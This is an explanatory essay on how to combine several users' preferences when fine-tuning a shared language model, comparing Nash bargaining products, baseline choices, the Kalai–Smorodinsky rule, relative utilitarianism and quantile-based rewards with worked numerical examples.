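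Zhong and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, three prompts and nine possible responses, giving 729 policies. Each party supplied between 150 and 6,000 comparisons, and half the parties supplied twice as many as the rest. At every sample size, the joint method came closer to the best Nash welfare than fitting each party separately did. Fitting one reward model to everyone's choices left a large shortfall that more data did not eliminate, even when each party had equal total weight. The simulation generated choices from the same kind of model that the algorithm assumes, so it supports the theory but does not show how well the method would work on a language model.

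### Small gains and large errors

Small errors in a reward model matter most for users who gain little. If the error in user i's gain is e_i, the product changes by a fraction of about e_1/g_1 + … + e_n/g_n, so each error counts in proportion to its share of the gain. User 1 gains only 1 from B. If the reward model scored B at 7.4 instead of 7 for user 1, B's product would be 68.6 and B would beat A. For user 2, who gains 7 from B, the score would have to rise above 9.1 for B to beat A. Errors in the baseline's score also matter, because they affect the gains from every policy. If user 1's reward for S were 5.5 instead of 6, the products would be 72 for A and 73.5 for B.

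A common precaution is to add a small constant to each factor, which keeps a reward of zero from making the whole product zero. *TriAlign* (2026) applies the product to social groups to make a language model equally truthful for all of them. It maximises the sum of log(R_i + ε), where R_i is the reward for group i and ε is a small positive number included for numerical stability. Adding ε means the rule is no longer exactly scale-invariant, because multiplying a group's rewards by 3 does not multiply ε by 3. The difference is negligible for large rewards but matters for those close to ε.

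Ahmed and Ghasemi don't use fitted rewards. They score an option for a user as twice the probability that the user would pick it over the user's own favourite, so the favourite scores 1 and an option that always loses to it scores 0. They then multiply the users' expected scores. The scores have no unit, but they still depend on how consistently people choose. Suppose Ana and Ben like opposite responses. Ana picks her favourite 95 per cent of the time, so Ben's favourite scores 0.10 for her. Ben picks his 73 per cent of the time, so Ana's favourite scores 0.54 for him. The product is 0.54 for Ana's favourite and 0.10 for Ben's, and no lottery gives a higher product than always choosing Ana's favourite. Ben loses, as he did under the sum, because distraction made his choices less consistent.

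Their study also measures how much welfare is lost when a system learns the scores while serving the users. The system shows two options in each round and sees which one each user prefers. To score the options for a particular user, it has to keep showing that user's favourite, which may be worthless to everybody else and so reduce the product to zero. With T rounds, K options and D users, the total loss grows at least as fast as T^(2/3) × min(K, D)^(1/3) in the worst case. For a single user, the loss under standard methods grows only with log T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and log T is about 14. Their two algorithms match the T^(2/3) growth, apart from logarithmic factors.

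### Nash weights for gradients

Developers can also apply the product to each step of training. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises a reward fastest. When there are several rewards, the developer needs one direction for all of them. Nash-MTL, which Aviv Navon and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats the choice as a bargain in which the baseline is leaving the model unchanged. The gain of reward m from a small step d is g_m · d, where g_m is its gradient, and the method picks the direction that maximises the product of these gains. The best direction is a weighted sum of the gradients, with positive weights α_m that satisfy

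α_m × (Gα)_m = 1 for every m,

where G is the table of inner products between the gradients. If one reward becomes ten times larger, so does its gradient, and its weight falls to a tenth, so the direction stays the same. For example, if two gradients are at right angles and one is ten times as long, adding them gives a direction close to the longer one, whereas the Nash weights give a direction halfway between them.

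*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) tested this method on language models, along with eight other ways of combining rewards and one of the paper's own. Its version of the method solves the equation approximately and keeps the weights within fixed limits, so the result can depend on scale again when a weight reaches its limit. The rewards represent objectives such as accuracy and brevity, not users. Applying the method to users would require a separate gradient for each user at every step.

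The Nash weights did not reliably protect every objective. The researchers trained small models to solve mathematics problems accurately, clearly and briefly. Under GRPO, accuracy fell substantially from its peak on both Qwen2.5 models while other objectives improved. With a simpler training algorithm, the Nash weights improved all three objectives on a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B, and equal weights did not. On a test of following instructions, also with the simpler algorithm, the results were:

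| | Helpfulness | Following instructions | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash weights | 0.628 | 0.674 | 0.961 |
| Equal weights | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |

Helpfulness here measures only length, up to 150 words, so it conflicts directly with brevity. It also varied much more across the three training runs with Nash weights (standard deviation 0.307) than with equal weights (0.032). In theory, every objective gains from a sufficiently small step in the Nash direction, but developers estimate the gradients from a sample of responses and take larger steps, so an objective can still get worse. Each step also uses the current model as its baseline, so the method does nothing to restore accuracy lost in earlier steps.

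## Which baseline should the gains be measured from?

If the developer measures gains from the current model S, maximizing the product of gains gives a lottery that picks A with probability 5/9 and B with probability 4/9. The developer could instead measure from each user's worst policy. That baseline is 0 for everybody, because C gives user 1 nothing and S gives users 2 and 3 nothing. Gains then equal rewards, so B wins, as it did under the product of rewards, and no lottery does better. Switching from the first baseline to the second lowers user 1's expected reward from 8.67 to 7 and raises that of users 2 and 3 from 5.33 to 7 each.

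User 1 does better with the first baseline because S already serves user 1 well, and the product gives more weight to users with small gains. At B, users 2 and 3 gain 7 from either baseline, but user 1 gains only 1 from S and 7 from the worst policy. An extra unit of reward for user 1 therefore counts seven times as much as one for user 2 if the baseline is S, and the same if it is the worst policy. Lahiri (1988), in *Monotonicity with Respect to the Disagreement Point and A New Solution*, finds it intuitive that raising one party's baseline should raise that party's payoff. This makes sense if the party has a right to keep its baseline payoff, but less sense if the baseline only reflects whose feedback trained the last model.

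The table gives the best lottery for five baselines. Rewards are for users 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

| Baseline | Rewards at the baseline | Choice | Rewards under the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model S | 6, 0, 0 | 5/9 A, 4/9 B | 8.67, 5.33, 5.33 |
| Each user's worst policy | 0, 0, 0 | B | 7, 7, 7 |
| Each user's worst policy among A, B and C | 0, 4, 4 | 2/3 B, 1/3 C | 4.67, 8, 8 |
| An even draw from all four policies | 5.75, 5.25, 5.25 | B | 7, 7, 7 |
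| A randomly chosen user's favourite | 3.33, 8, 8 | 0.54 B, 0.46 C | 3.78, 8.38, 8.38 |

User 1's reward ranges from 3.78 to 8.67, although nobody's preferences change and the developer can build the same policies in every row.

### The reward model's own zero

If a developer multiplies rewards without subtracting anything, the baseline is the reward model's own zero. Zhong and colleagues set that zero with the constant C₀, which cannot be inferred from comparisons but can change which policy wins. They require only that C₀ exceed the largest possible magnitude of the rest of the reward, and their guarantees apply to whichever value the developer chooses.

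A large constant also brings back the problem that the product was meant to solve. If C₀ is much larger than a reward r, then ln(C₀ + r) is close to ln C₀ + r/C₀, so maximising the product is nearly the same as maximising the sum. In the three-user example, suppose the developer adds 100 to every reward and then multiplies. B wins with the original rewards, A wins if user 1's rewards were tripled beforehand, and C wins if they were halved. The utilitarian sum gives the same three winners. Measuring gains from an outcome such as S avoids this because any added constant cancels.

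In *GTALIGN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a language model to maximise √(UL), where U is the user's welfare and L is the model's. Both are weighted averages of scores such as answer quality and brevity. The formula subtracts nothing, so the baseline is the bottom of the scoring scale. Zhu and colleagues argue for the product because it is zero if either side gets nothing and because it favours improvements for the worse-off side. Neither argument shows where zero should be, which matters because a score for reasoning in a prescribed way makes up 40 per cent of L. A model that always earns full marks for this has an L of at least 0.4 however bad its answers are, which affects the product in the same way as lowering the model's baseline by 0.4.

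### Each user's worst outcome

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models act in 1,535 high-stakes situations, each written as a two-player game. To compute Nash welfare, it measures each player's gain from that player's lowest payoff in the game. The paper chooses this baseline so that adding a constant to a player's payoffs changes nothing, but measuring from any other outcome of the game would have the same effect. The choice makes little difference in this test, because the product, the sum and the smaller of the two payoffs identify the same best outcomes in 90 per cent of the scenarios, and the games are symmetric, so neither player starts with an advantage. The baseline may matter more for a shared model, whose users seldom start from equal positions.

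The worst outcome also depends on which options are listed, including ones nobody would choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) show this in a different setting in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, where a person is unsure which moral theory is right. They treat the theories as bargainers because there may be no common unit for comparing what is at stake under each. They raise each theory's gain to the power of the person's confidence in that theory, then multiply the results.

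In one of their examples, Abdullah has to choose between grant applications. He is torn between a theory on which all sentient creatures matter and one on which only humans do. The fourth application proposes migraine research that would inject rats with an enormous number of random chemicals. Suppose he is equally confident in both theories and measures gains from each theory's worst option:

| | Cash transfers | Vegan leaflets | Disease control | Rat experiments |
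|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if all creatures matter | 10 | 20 | 15 | −50 |
| Value if only humans matter | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Product without the rat experiments | 0 | 0 | **45** | – |
| Product with the rat experiments | **600** | 0 | 585 | 0 |

Adding the fourth application, for the rat experiments, changes Abdullah's choice from disease control to cash transfers, although neither theory favours the experiments. The experiments lower the first theory's baseline from 10 to −50, which makes its gains from the other three options almost equal (60, 70 and 65), so the second theory's gains determine the choice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore suggest taking each theory's worst outcome from the Pareto efficient options only. In the three-user example, this means ignoring S, which is worse for everybody than A. The baselines of users 2 and 3 then rise to 4, and the choice changes from B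 to a lottery between B and C.

With language models, the worst outcome is hard to identify. A developer who finds gibberish, insults or dangerous advice can search longer and find responses that a user likes even less. Reward models are also likely to be least accurate for such responses, because users rarely compare them. If the baseline is far below every serious option, the product behaves almost like a sum again, with each user's reward divided by the distance from that user's worst outcome.

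### The starting model, a coin toss and a random user's favourite

The model before fine-tuning is an easy baseline to measure, because the developer already has it and can average each user's rewards over a sample of its responses. Using it assumes that users are entitled to whatever reward that model happens to give them. A user whose language and interests are common in the training text may start with a high reward, and therefore get more weight. The choice of starting baseline can also affect later rounds of training. If the developer deploys B and uses it as the baseline for the next version, no change benefits everybody, so B stays. If the developer starts from S and deploys the lottery between A and B, that lottery stays too.

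Another option is a coin toss between two responses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses this as the zero of each user's welfare. The paper adds the welfares up, so the choice of zero doesn't affect which policy is best, but it would if they were multiplied. Suppose two users disagree about a single pair of responses. Making either response more likely than 50 per cent helps one user and hurts the other, so the developer has to keep tossing the coin. Both can gain only if the developer considers many prompts together and lets each user win on the prompts where that user cares more.

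Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe the same effect with moral theories. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must donate money either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She is equally confident in two theories. The donation matters far more under one, and the killing under the other. If she maximizes the product of gains for each question separately, measuring gains from the worse option, she tosses a coin both times. If she treats the two questions as one choice between four combinations, she lets two die and gives to extinction prevention. On scales from −10 to 10, this combination scores 9 under both theories and the pair of coin tosses scores 0. A developer who applies the product prompt by prompt could miss such compromises, which are available when the options are whole policies.

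A third baseline is the *random dictator*, in which the developer picks a user at random and deploys that user's favourite policy. In the three-user example, this gives A with probability 1/3 and C with probability 2/3. The lottery depends only on each user's first choice, so it doesn't need a scale or a zero. It is ambiguous when a user has several favourites that other users value differently. It also gives a strong starting position to any large group that shares a favourite, as users 2 and 3 do here. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) starts the bargaining between moral theories similarly, by giving each theory a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's confidence in it. A shared model has no budget to divide, but a developer could let each user decide how it behaves in an equal share of conversations, which amounts to the random dictator.

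The baseline could also be life without the system, so that a gain is what the system adds for that user. Reward models are poorly suited to measuring this, because if users compare responses only with other responses, their choices contain no information about how a response compares with having no assistant. The developer would have to ask users about that directly.

This baseline can also give great power to people who hardly need the system. Suppose 99 users want a formal tone, one wants a casual tone, and each values their favourite at 1 more than the alternative. Having no system would be 100 worse than the casual tone for each of the 99, but no worse than the formal tone for the remaining user. The product then selects the casual tone with certainty, because each of the 99 gains at least 100 either way and an extra 1 hardly changes their factor. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the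 general condition for two moral theories. Under it, a theory held with 1 per cent confidence can determine the decision if the baseline is bad enough according to the other theory.

### Threat advantage

In bargaining between people, the baseline is what happens if they fail to agree, so whoever would suffer least from failure gets the better deal. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". His example came from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, in which neighbors, a pianist and a trumpeter, have to divide the evenings for playing between them. The trumpeter would rather they both played at once than have silence, while the pianist would prefer silence. The trumpeter therefore gets more evenings, only because he minds the noise less.

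Amartya Sen had made a similar point the year before in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. Workers facing unemployment may accept terrible wages because they would otherwise starve, but that does not make the wages a good outcome. Sen accepted that a bargaining solution might predict what people will agree to, but objected to treating the prediction as a moral recommendation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economics and Economic Justice* reports Brian Barry's related criticism that there is little room for redistribution if the baseline reflects how strong people would be in a state of nature, without laws or institutions.

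One reply keeps the rule and changes the baseline. David Gauthier, who based a theory of morality on bargaining, excluded from the baseline anything people could gain by preying on each other. *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* goes further and treats disagreement points as rights, chosen so that everyone has equal bargaining power. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that moral theories bargain only metaphorically, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. They think the disagreement point should be chosen for the quality of the decisions it leads to.

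Developers are in much the same position. Users don't negotiate with each other, and user 1 can't threaten to keep S in place. S is the baseline only if the developer makes it one. The objection then applies to that choice. If S favours user 1 because people like user 1 supplied most of the earlier feedback, measuring gains from S rewards them a second time for supplying it.

These replies answer the charge of rewarding threats, but they also mean that the product alone cannot establish that an outcome is fair. A developer also cannot make the baseline fair by giving every user the same reward there, because reward levels are not comparable between users. The developer can, however, apply the same procedure to everyone, such as taking each user's worst efficient policy. The table of baselines shows that several such procedures lead to different choices.

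### Equal shares of the best attainable gain

The rule proposed by Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, uses a second reference point as well as the baseline. The ideal point lists the best reward each user could get separately. If b_i is user i's baseline reward and m_i is the best one, user i's share of the best attainable gain is

share_i(π) = (R_i(π) − b_i) / (m_i − b_i).

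The rule selects the policy or lottery that makes the smallest share as large as possible. With two users and policies that can be mixed, this gives both users the same share. The rule is affine-invariant because the subtractions cancel each user's zero point and the division cancels the scale.

Measured from S, user 1's best gain is 4, from A. Users 2 and 3 would each gain 10 from C, but C would leave user 1 worse off than S. The most they can gain without doing so is 7.43 each, from a lottery that selects B with probability 6/7 and C with probability 1/7. The rule then selects A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. User 1 gains 2.8 and the others gain 5.2 each, which are 70 per cent of 4 and 7.43 respectively. Measured from the worst policies, each user's best reward is 10, and the rule selects B, which also gives each user 70 per cent of the best reward.

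The ideal point also depends on which options the developer counts as available to each user. If gains are measured from S, counting C as available to users 2 and 3 raises their best gain from 7.43 to 10 and lowers the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.43.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's independence condition with *individual monotonicity*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their complaint about independence was that it makes the solution ignore how much each side sacrifices relative to what it could have had. Individual monotonicity says that if the set of options grows in a way that favours one user, that user must not end up worse off. The product of gains can violate it. Suppose two users have baselines of 0 and can choose between three policies or mix them:

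- X gives them rewards of 10 and 0.
- Y gives them 7 and 7.
- Z gives them 0 and 10.

Both rules select Y. The developer then makes a version of Z that is less unpleasant for the first user and equally good for the second, and adds it as policy W, with rewards of 5 and 10. The product rule now selects a lottery between W and Y, and the first user's expected reward falls from 7 to 5.83. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule keeps Y, because both users' best rewards are still 10 and no lottery gives both of them more than 70 per cent of that.

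For two people, Nash's rule is the only efficient, symmetric and affine-invariant rule that satisfies independence, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is the only one that satisfies monotonicity (Rachmilevitch, *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*). Rachmilevitch's earlier paper, *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* (2010), derives the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule from a weaker form of independence and a condition like Lahiri's about raising baselines.

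To be monotonic, the rule has to let options it never selects influence the result. If C becomes unavailable in the three-user example, users 2 and 3 can gain at most 7 from S instead of 7.43, so the probability of A rises from 0.6 to 0.64 and their rewards fall. Some people will see this as a flaw and others as what a compromise should do when one side's prospects get worse.

Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, measures how far apart the two rules can be. With two players, and gains scaled so that each player's best is 1, the distance between the chosen points never exceeds about 0.37. It reaches that value when the available gains are (1, 0), (1/2, 1), (0, 1) and any mixture of these. The product selects (1/2, 1), which gives the second player their best possible gain, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both players 2/3. Steinerberger cites some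 experimental evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome.

With three or more users, maximising the smallest share can leave one user with less than they could have had at no loss to the others. For example, a policy with shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 ties with one that gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, because their smallest shares are equal. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) extends the rule to any number of people by maximising the smallest share first, then the second smallest, and so on, which selects the second policy. This version is efficient and remains affine-invariant.

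The choice of baseline is no less important under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule than under the product. Matt and colleagues show that several existing schemes for limiting household solar power are all versions of this rule, and differ only in the baseline and the best outcome they assume. Suppose two households could each generate 10 kilowatts. One uses 8 kilowatts and the other 2, and the grid can absorb 5 kilowatts beyond their combined use. If the baseline is generating nothing, each household may generate 7.5 kilowatts. If the baseline is covering its own use, the first may generate 9 and the second 6. In the three-user example, user 1's reward is 8.8 when the baseline is S and 4 when it is a randomly chosen user's favourite, so the reward varies about as much as under the product.

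### Rescaling every user's rewards from 0 to 1

A developer can also use the two reference points to put users' rewards on a common scale and then add them. Under *relative utilitarianism*, each user's worst option scores 0, the best scores 1, and the others fall in between in proportion to their rewards. These scores equal the Kalai–Smorodinsky shares when the baseline is each user's worst option and the best reward is the highest on the list. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule maximises the smallest score, Nash's rule maximises the product, and relative utilitarianism maximises the sum. All three rules are affine-invariant.

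In the three-user example, the totals are 1.8 for A, 2.1 for B, 2.0 for C and 0.6 for S, so B wins. If the developer leaves S off the list, the worst reward of users 2 and 3 rises from 0 to 4, each of their scores for B falls from 0.7 to 0.5, and C wins by 2.0 to 1.7. Standardising by mean and spread led to the same switch. Rescaling also changes Abdullah's decision. With three applications, disease control leads with a total of 1.4, but adding the rat experiments puts cash transfers ahead by 1.86 to 1.83.

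Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the product and the rescaled sum are about equally good in this respect, since a developer of either rule can restrict the reference points to efficient options. In their 2019 draft, they tentatively preferred summing after equalising some measure of spread, such as the range or the standard deviation. One reason was that the product can give different answers to Jenny's questions depending on whether she takes them together or separately. Another was that it ranks splitting a charitable budget between two causes no higher than tossing a coin and giving everything to one of them, if the value of each cause rises in proportion to the money spent. In the version published in 2024, they call it an open question which approach is better.

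Unlike the other two rules, the sum can give one user everything for a tiny advantage in the total. Steinerberger considers two players whose rescaled gains can be (1, 0), (0, 1), any mixture of these, or (1, ε) for some small ε > 0. The sum selects (1, ε), because 1 + ε is more than 1. The product and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both give each player about 1/2. For a shared model, a minor side benefit to one user could therefore decide whose favourite policy everybody gets.

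Rescaling each user's rewards to run from 0 to 1 also makes the user's weight depend on only two options, the best and the worst. Suppose a developer finds these two in a sample of responses, and rewards follow a normal distribution. The average gap between them is then about 3.1 standard deviations with ten responses and 6.5 with a thousand, so sampling more responses for one user than for another would reduce the first user's weight. Even with equal samples, a user who strongly dislikes a few rare responses would have less influence over the ordinary ones.

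## How do ranks and quantiles replace the reward scale?

Rescaling from 0 to 1 compares an option with two others, a user's best and worst. A *quantile score* compares it with a whole reference distribution of policies or responses. If an option gives user i a reward of r, its quantile score is

F_i(r) = the share of the reference distribution that gives user i a reward of r or less.

An option scores 0.9 for a user who finds 90 per cent of the distribution no better than that option. Every user's scores lie between 0 and 1, so a developer can add up each option's scores across users, or choose the option whose lowest score is highest.

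The score depends only on the order of a user's rewards, so any change that preserves the order leaves it intact. The bargaining rules are guaranteed to give the same result only under affine changes. Suppose user 1's reward for B rises from 7 to 9. User 1 still ranks the policies A, B, S, C, so no quantile score changes. But if the developer measures gains from S and doesn't use lotteries, B's product of gains rises from 49 to 147 and overtakes A's 64. B also overtakes A under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, because B's smallest share of the best attainable gain rises from 0.25 to 0.75, while A's is 0.57. Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, note that such distortions can arise by accident when developers fit rewards to comparisons, or deliberately when people exaggerate.

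Quantile scores lose information about how much better one option is than another. Suppose a user finds 99 of 100 reference responses almost equally good and the other one dangerous. The dangerous response scores 0.01, the worst of the others 0.02 and the best 1. The only difference that matters to the user is reduced to 0.01, while trivial differences among the other 99 responses span 0.98. If the user supplied few choices, the order of those 99 responses may be mostly noise, yet it counts as much as another user's firm preferences.

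### How the reference distribution acts as a scale

The difference between two options' scores is the share of the reference distribution that a user ranks above the worse option but not above the better one. The reference distribution therefore determines how far apart the scores are, as the reward scale did before. In the three-user example, suppose first that the reference distribution is 70 per cent S and 10 per cent each A, B and C. Then suppose that it is 70 per cent C and 10 per cent each A, B and S.

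| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mostly S:** user 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Users 2 and 3, each | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Total | 2.6 | **2.7** | 2.1 |
| **Mostly C:** user 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Users 2 and 3, each | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1.4 | 1.5 | **2.7** |

B wins in the first case and C in the second, although nobody's rewards change. When the distribution is mostly C, the step from B up to C grows from 0.1 to 0.7 for users 2 and 3, and the step from B down to C shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2 for user 1. Maximising the lowest score also selects B in the first case, with 0.9, and C in the second, with 0.7. This dependence on the distribution is at least easier to see than dependence on a fitted scale, because the developer chooses one distribution for everybody, whereas a user's fitted scale may depend on how distracted that user was.

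Quantile scores can also misrepresent one user's preferences about lotteries. User 1 prefers B to a coin toss between A and C. If 70 per cent of the reference distribution is A and 10 per cent each is B, C and S, user 1's scores are 1 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. The coin toss then averages 0.55 and beats B. To avoid this, a developer can rank whole policies, including lotteries, by expected reward before computing any quantiles. This keeps user 1's preference for B, but changing the rewards for single outcomes can now change the ranking of policies even if the order of those outcomes stays the same. For example, squaring user 1's rewards gives B 49 and the coin toss an average of 50, so the coin toss ranks above B.

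### Measuring policies by volume

Alamdari and colleagues compute quantiles over whole policies for environments that the developer knows completely, including the probabilities of moving from one situation to another. These environments have finitely many situations and actions but infinitely many policies, because the probabilities with which a policy chooses actions can vary continuously. They therefore measure the volume of a set of policies instead of counting the policies in it.

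A policy's *occupancy* lists how often the policy takes each action in each situation in the long run. These frequencies can't be negative, they add up to 1, and the policy must enter each situation as often as it leaves. All the lists that meet these conditions form a shape with flat faces, the *occupancy polytope*. A user's expected reward is found by multiplying each frequency by the user's reward for that action in that situation, then adding the results. Policies that are equally good for a user therefore lie on a flat cut through the polytope, and a policy's quantile score is the share of the polytope's volume on the worse side of its cut.

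If A, B, C and S are four actions in a single situation, the polytope is a tetrahedron with one policy at each corner and the lotteries in between. B then scores 0.775 for user 1 and 0.85 for users 2 and 3.

A policy is *q-quantile fair* if it scores at least q for every user. Alamdari and colleagues describe such a policy as being in each user's top q share, but their formula puts it in the top 1 − q. The idea comes from *Fair Division via Quantile Shares* (2023), which concerns dividing indivisible items among people. There, a person compares an allocation with all the possible ones, and the general guarantee depends on an assumption, the Erdős Matching Conjecture. For policies, no such assumption is necessary, and the guaranteed q is twice as high. If ℓ is the number of situations multiplied by the number of actions, there is always a policy with

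q = ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ−1), which is never less than 1/e, or about 0.368.

In other words, some policy is always in every user's top 63.2 per cent.

The polytope's centroid, its average point, achieves this. By Grünbaum's inequality, a flat cut through the centroid of a convex shape in d dimensions leaves at least (d/(d + 1))^d of the volume on each side. A triangle illustrates the formula, because its centroid is two-thirds of the way from any corner to the middle of the opposite side. A cut through the centroid parallel to that side separates off a smaller triangle with two-thirds of the height and width, and therefore 4/9 of the area. *Partitions of Mass-Distributions and of Convex Bodies by Hyperplanes* extends the known 4/9 bound for flat convex shapes to more dimensions. The bound falls towards 1/e as d grows.

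A user's rewards determine only the angle of the cut, so the centroid meets the guarantee for any number of users with any preferences. But it may be a poor choice because it doesn't take those preferences into account. In the three-user example, the centroid is an even lottery over all four policies, including S, and scores 0.45 for user 1 and 0.49 for the others, well below B.

No higher guarantee is possible. Suppose there are ℓ actions in one situation, and ℓ users who each object to a different action. Any policy must take some action with a probability of at least 1/ℓ. For the user who objects to that action, the policies that are no better are those that take it at least as often, and they fill at most ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ−1) of the volume. Alamdari and colleagues present this example with users who each want a different action. But with such users and many actions, an even lottery would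 score about 0.63 for everyone under their formula, so the proof works only with users who object.

### Searching for the fairest policy

The guarantee covers the worst case, and most sets of users allow a higher q. Alamdari and colleagues find the highest one by binary search:

1. Pick a value of q, and find the expected reward that each user needs for a score of q.
2. Use linear programming to check whether any policy gives all users at least those rewards.
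3. Try a higher q if one does and a lower q if none does, halving the remaining range each time.

In the example, a q of 0.75 requires rewards of 6.89 for user 1 and 6.43 for users 2 and 3. B meets this by giving everyone 7, so the search moves up to 0.875. This requires 7.53 and 7.18, which no lottery provides, so the search moves down. It ends near 0.82, with a lottery that selects B with about 93 per cent probability and A otherwise.

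If several policies share the highest q, Alamdari and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the largest total reward, so that the result is Pareto efficient. They first rescale each user's rewards to run from 0 to 1, because otherwise the choice would again depend on users' scales.

Calculating the volumes takes the most computation. Randomised algorithms can approximate them in a reasonable time, but Alamdari and colleagues drew 500,000 random policies for their simulation of warehouse inspections and fitted a curve to each user's rewards instead. They think the approach needs better algorithms to go beyond thousands of users, situations and actions.

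Measuring by volume also leaves the result dependent on the list of options. In the example, removing S, which nobody wanted, turns the tetrahedron into a triangle and lowers the highest q to 0.58. The fairest lottery then combines B with a 9 per cent chance of C instead of a 7 per cent chance of A, and User 1's expected reward falls from 7.20 to 6.39.

Even for a fixed list of actions, there is more than one way to weight all policies equally. Suppose an agent can either answer a question directly or search one of ten sources first. If the developer draws the probability of searching uniformly between 0 and 1, a policy that searches 90 per cent of the time searches at least as often as 90 per cent of policies. If the developer instead weights policies by volume in the occupancy polytope, the figure is only 35 per cent (0.9 to the tenth power), because policies that search often have more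 room to vary how they divide their searches among the ten sources. A user who cares only about searching more would therefore score this policy at 0.9 or 0.35, depending on the weighting. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe a similar problem in inferring rewards from behaviour. Giving equal weight to every reward function within a cube makes some policies more likely to be optimal than others.

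### Samples in place of volumes

A language model has too many possible responses for anyone to compute a volume. Developers can instead draw responses to the same prompt from a reference model, usually the model before fine-tuning, and count how many of them a new response matches or beats.

Poddar and colleagues took a step in this direction in 2024 by replacing a user's reward for an option with the average probability that the user would prefer it to options sampled from the data. They did this to deal with the different scales of users' rewards, and it improved the policies they trained in simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks. The scores lie between 0 and 1 but still depend on how consistently a user chooses. Ana picks the better of two responses 95 per cent of the time and Ben 73 per cent. If the comparison set is just those two responses, the scores are 0.725 and 0.275 for Ana,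 and 0.615 and 0.385 for Ben. Ana's preference then counts about twice as much as Ben's, compared with three times under the raw rewards. Quantile scores would be 1 and 0.5 for both users.

In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) use a reward that is almost exactly a quantile, called the calibrated reward. It is the share of the reference model's responses that a response beats, counting ties as half. They prove that it stays the same when any strictly increasing function is applied to the reward model's scores. Its average over a policy's responses is the policy's win rate, the probability that the policy's response beats one from the reference model.

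How ties are counted makes no difference if every response gets a different reward, but it can matter for a short list of policies. Suppose B makes up 70 per cent of the reference distribution, and A, C and S make up 10 per cent each. B wins with 2.7 to C's 2.1 if ties count in full, but C wins with 1.95 to B's 1.65 if they count as half.

The number of samples limits the precision of the estimated scores. With K samples for a prompt, the estimated scores of all possible responses are within √(ln(2/δ)/(2K)) of the true ones with probability at least 1 − δ. Balashankar and colleagues used 100 samples, which gives a margin of 0.14 at 95 per cent confidence. Reducing the margin to 0.014 would take 10,000 samples per prompt.

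They trained models to be helpful, to be harmless and to summarise Reddit posts. For the same drift from the starting model, the calibrated rewards gave higher win rates than other methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and similar win rates on summarisation. A larger language model judged the responses, and its judgements matched human preferences about 77 per cent of the time.

Balashankar and colleagues also apply a function such as e^(10u) to the score u when the system will generate several responses and keep the best. This makes sense for one reward model, because only the top responses then matter, but with several users it can change which option wins. In the table's first case, where the distribution is mostly S, B has the highest total of plain scores, but C does after the transformation because it is the favourite of users 2 and 3. A developer who adds up quantile scores has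 therefore chosen one of many possible functions of rank. Maximising the lowest score avoids this choice, since applying the same increasing function to everybody's scores doesn't change which option has the highest minimum.

### Training on quantile rewards

Quantiles also solve a technical problem in training. To find the ideal policy under a drift penalty of weight λ, a developer multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the response's reward, and divides by the total. Rare responses with very high rewards dominate the total, so it is hard to estimate from samples. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate that a reasonable estimate would take about 10^40 samples if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and λ is 0.1.

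Replacing rewards with quantile scores removes the need to estimate the total. If ties are negligible, the reference model's responses have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the reward model, so the total is exactly λ(e^(1/λ) − 1). At the start of training, the method raises the probability of responses that score above a fixed threshold and lowers the probability of the rest. The threshold is 0.77 when λ is 0.1 and 0.95 when λ is 0.01. Rescaling a reward model doesn't change its quantile scores, so a given λ means the same for every reward model.

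Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt. With one, the score is 1 if the new response is at least as good as the reference response and 0 otherwise. One reference response was enough when the training responses came from a stronger model. When they came from the reference model itself, more reference responses gave better results. On LeetCode programming problems, an eight-billion-parameter model passed 32.7 per cent of the test cases on average after this training, up from 20.9 per cent before. The best of the other methods tested reached 30.2 per cent.

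If the trained model improves far beyond the reference model, nearly all its responses score close to 1, so the scores barely distinguish between them. Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference model between rounds of training. With several users, each update would also change the steps between options and could change the winner, as the move from mostly S to mostly C did.

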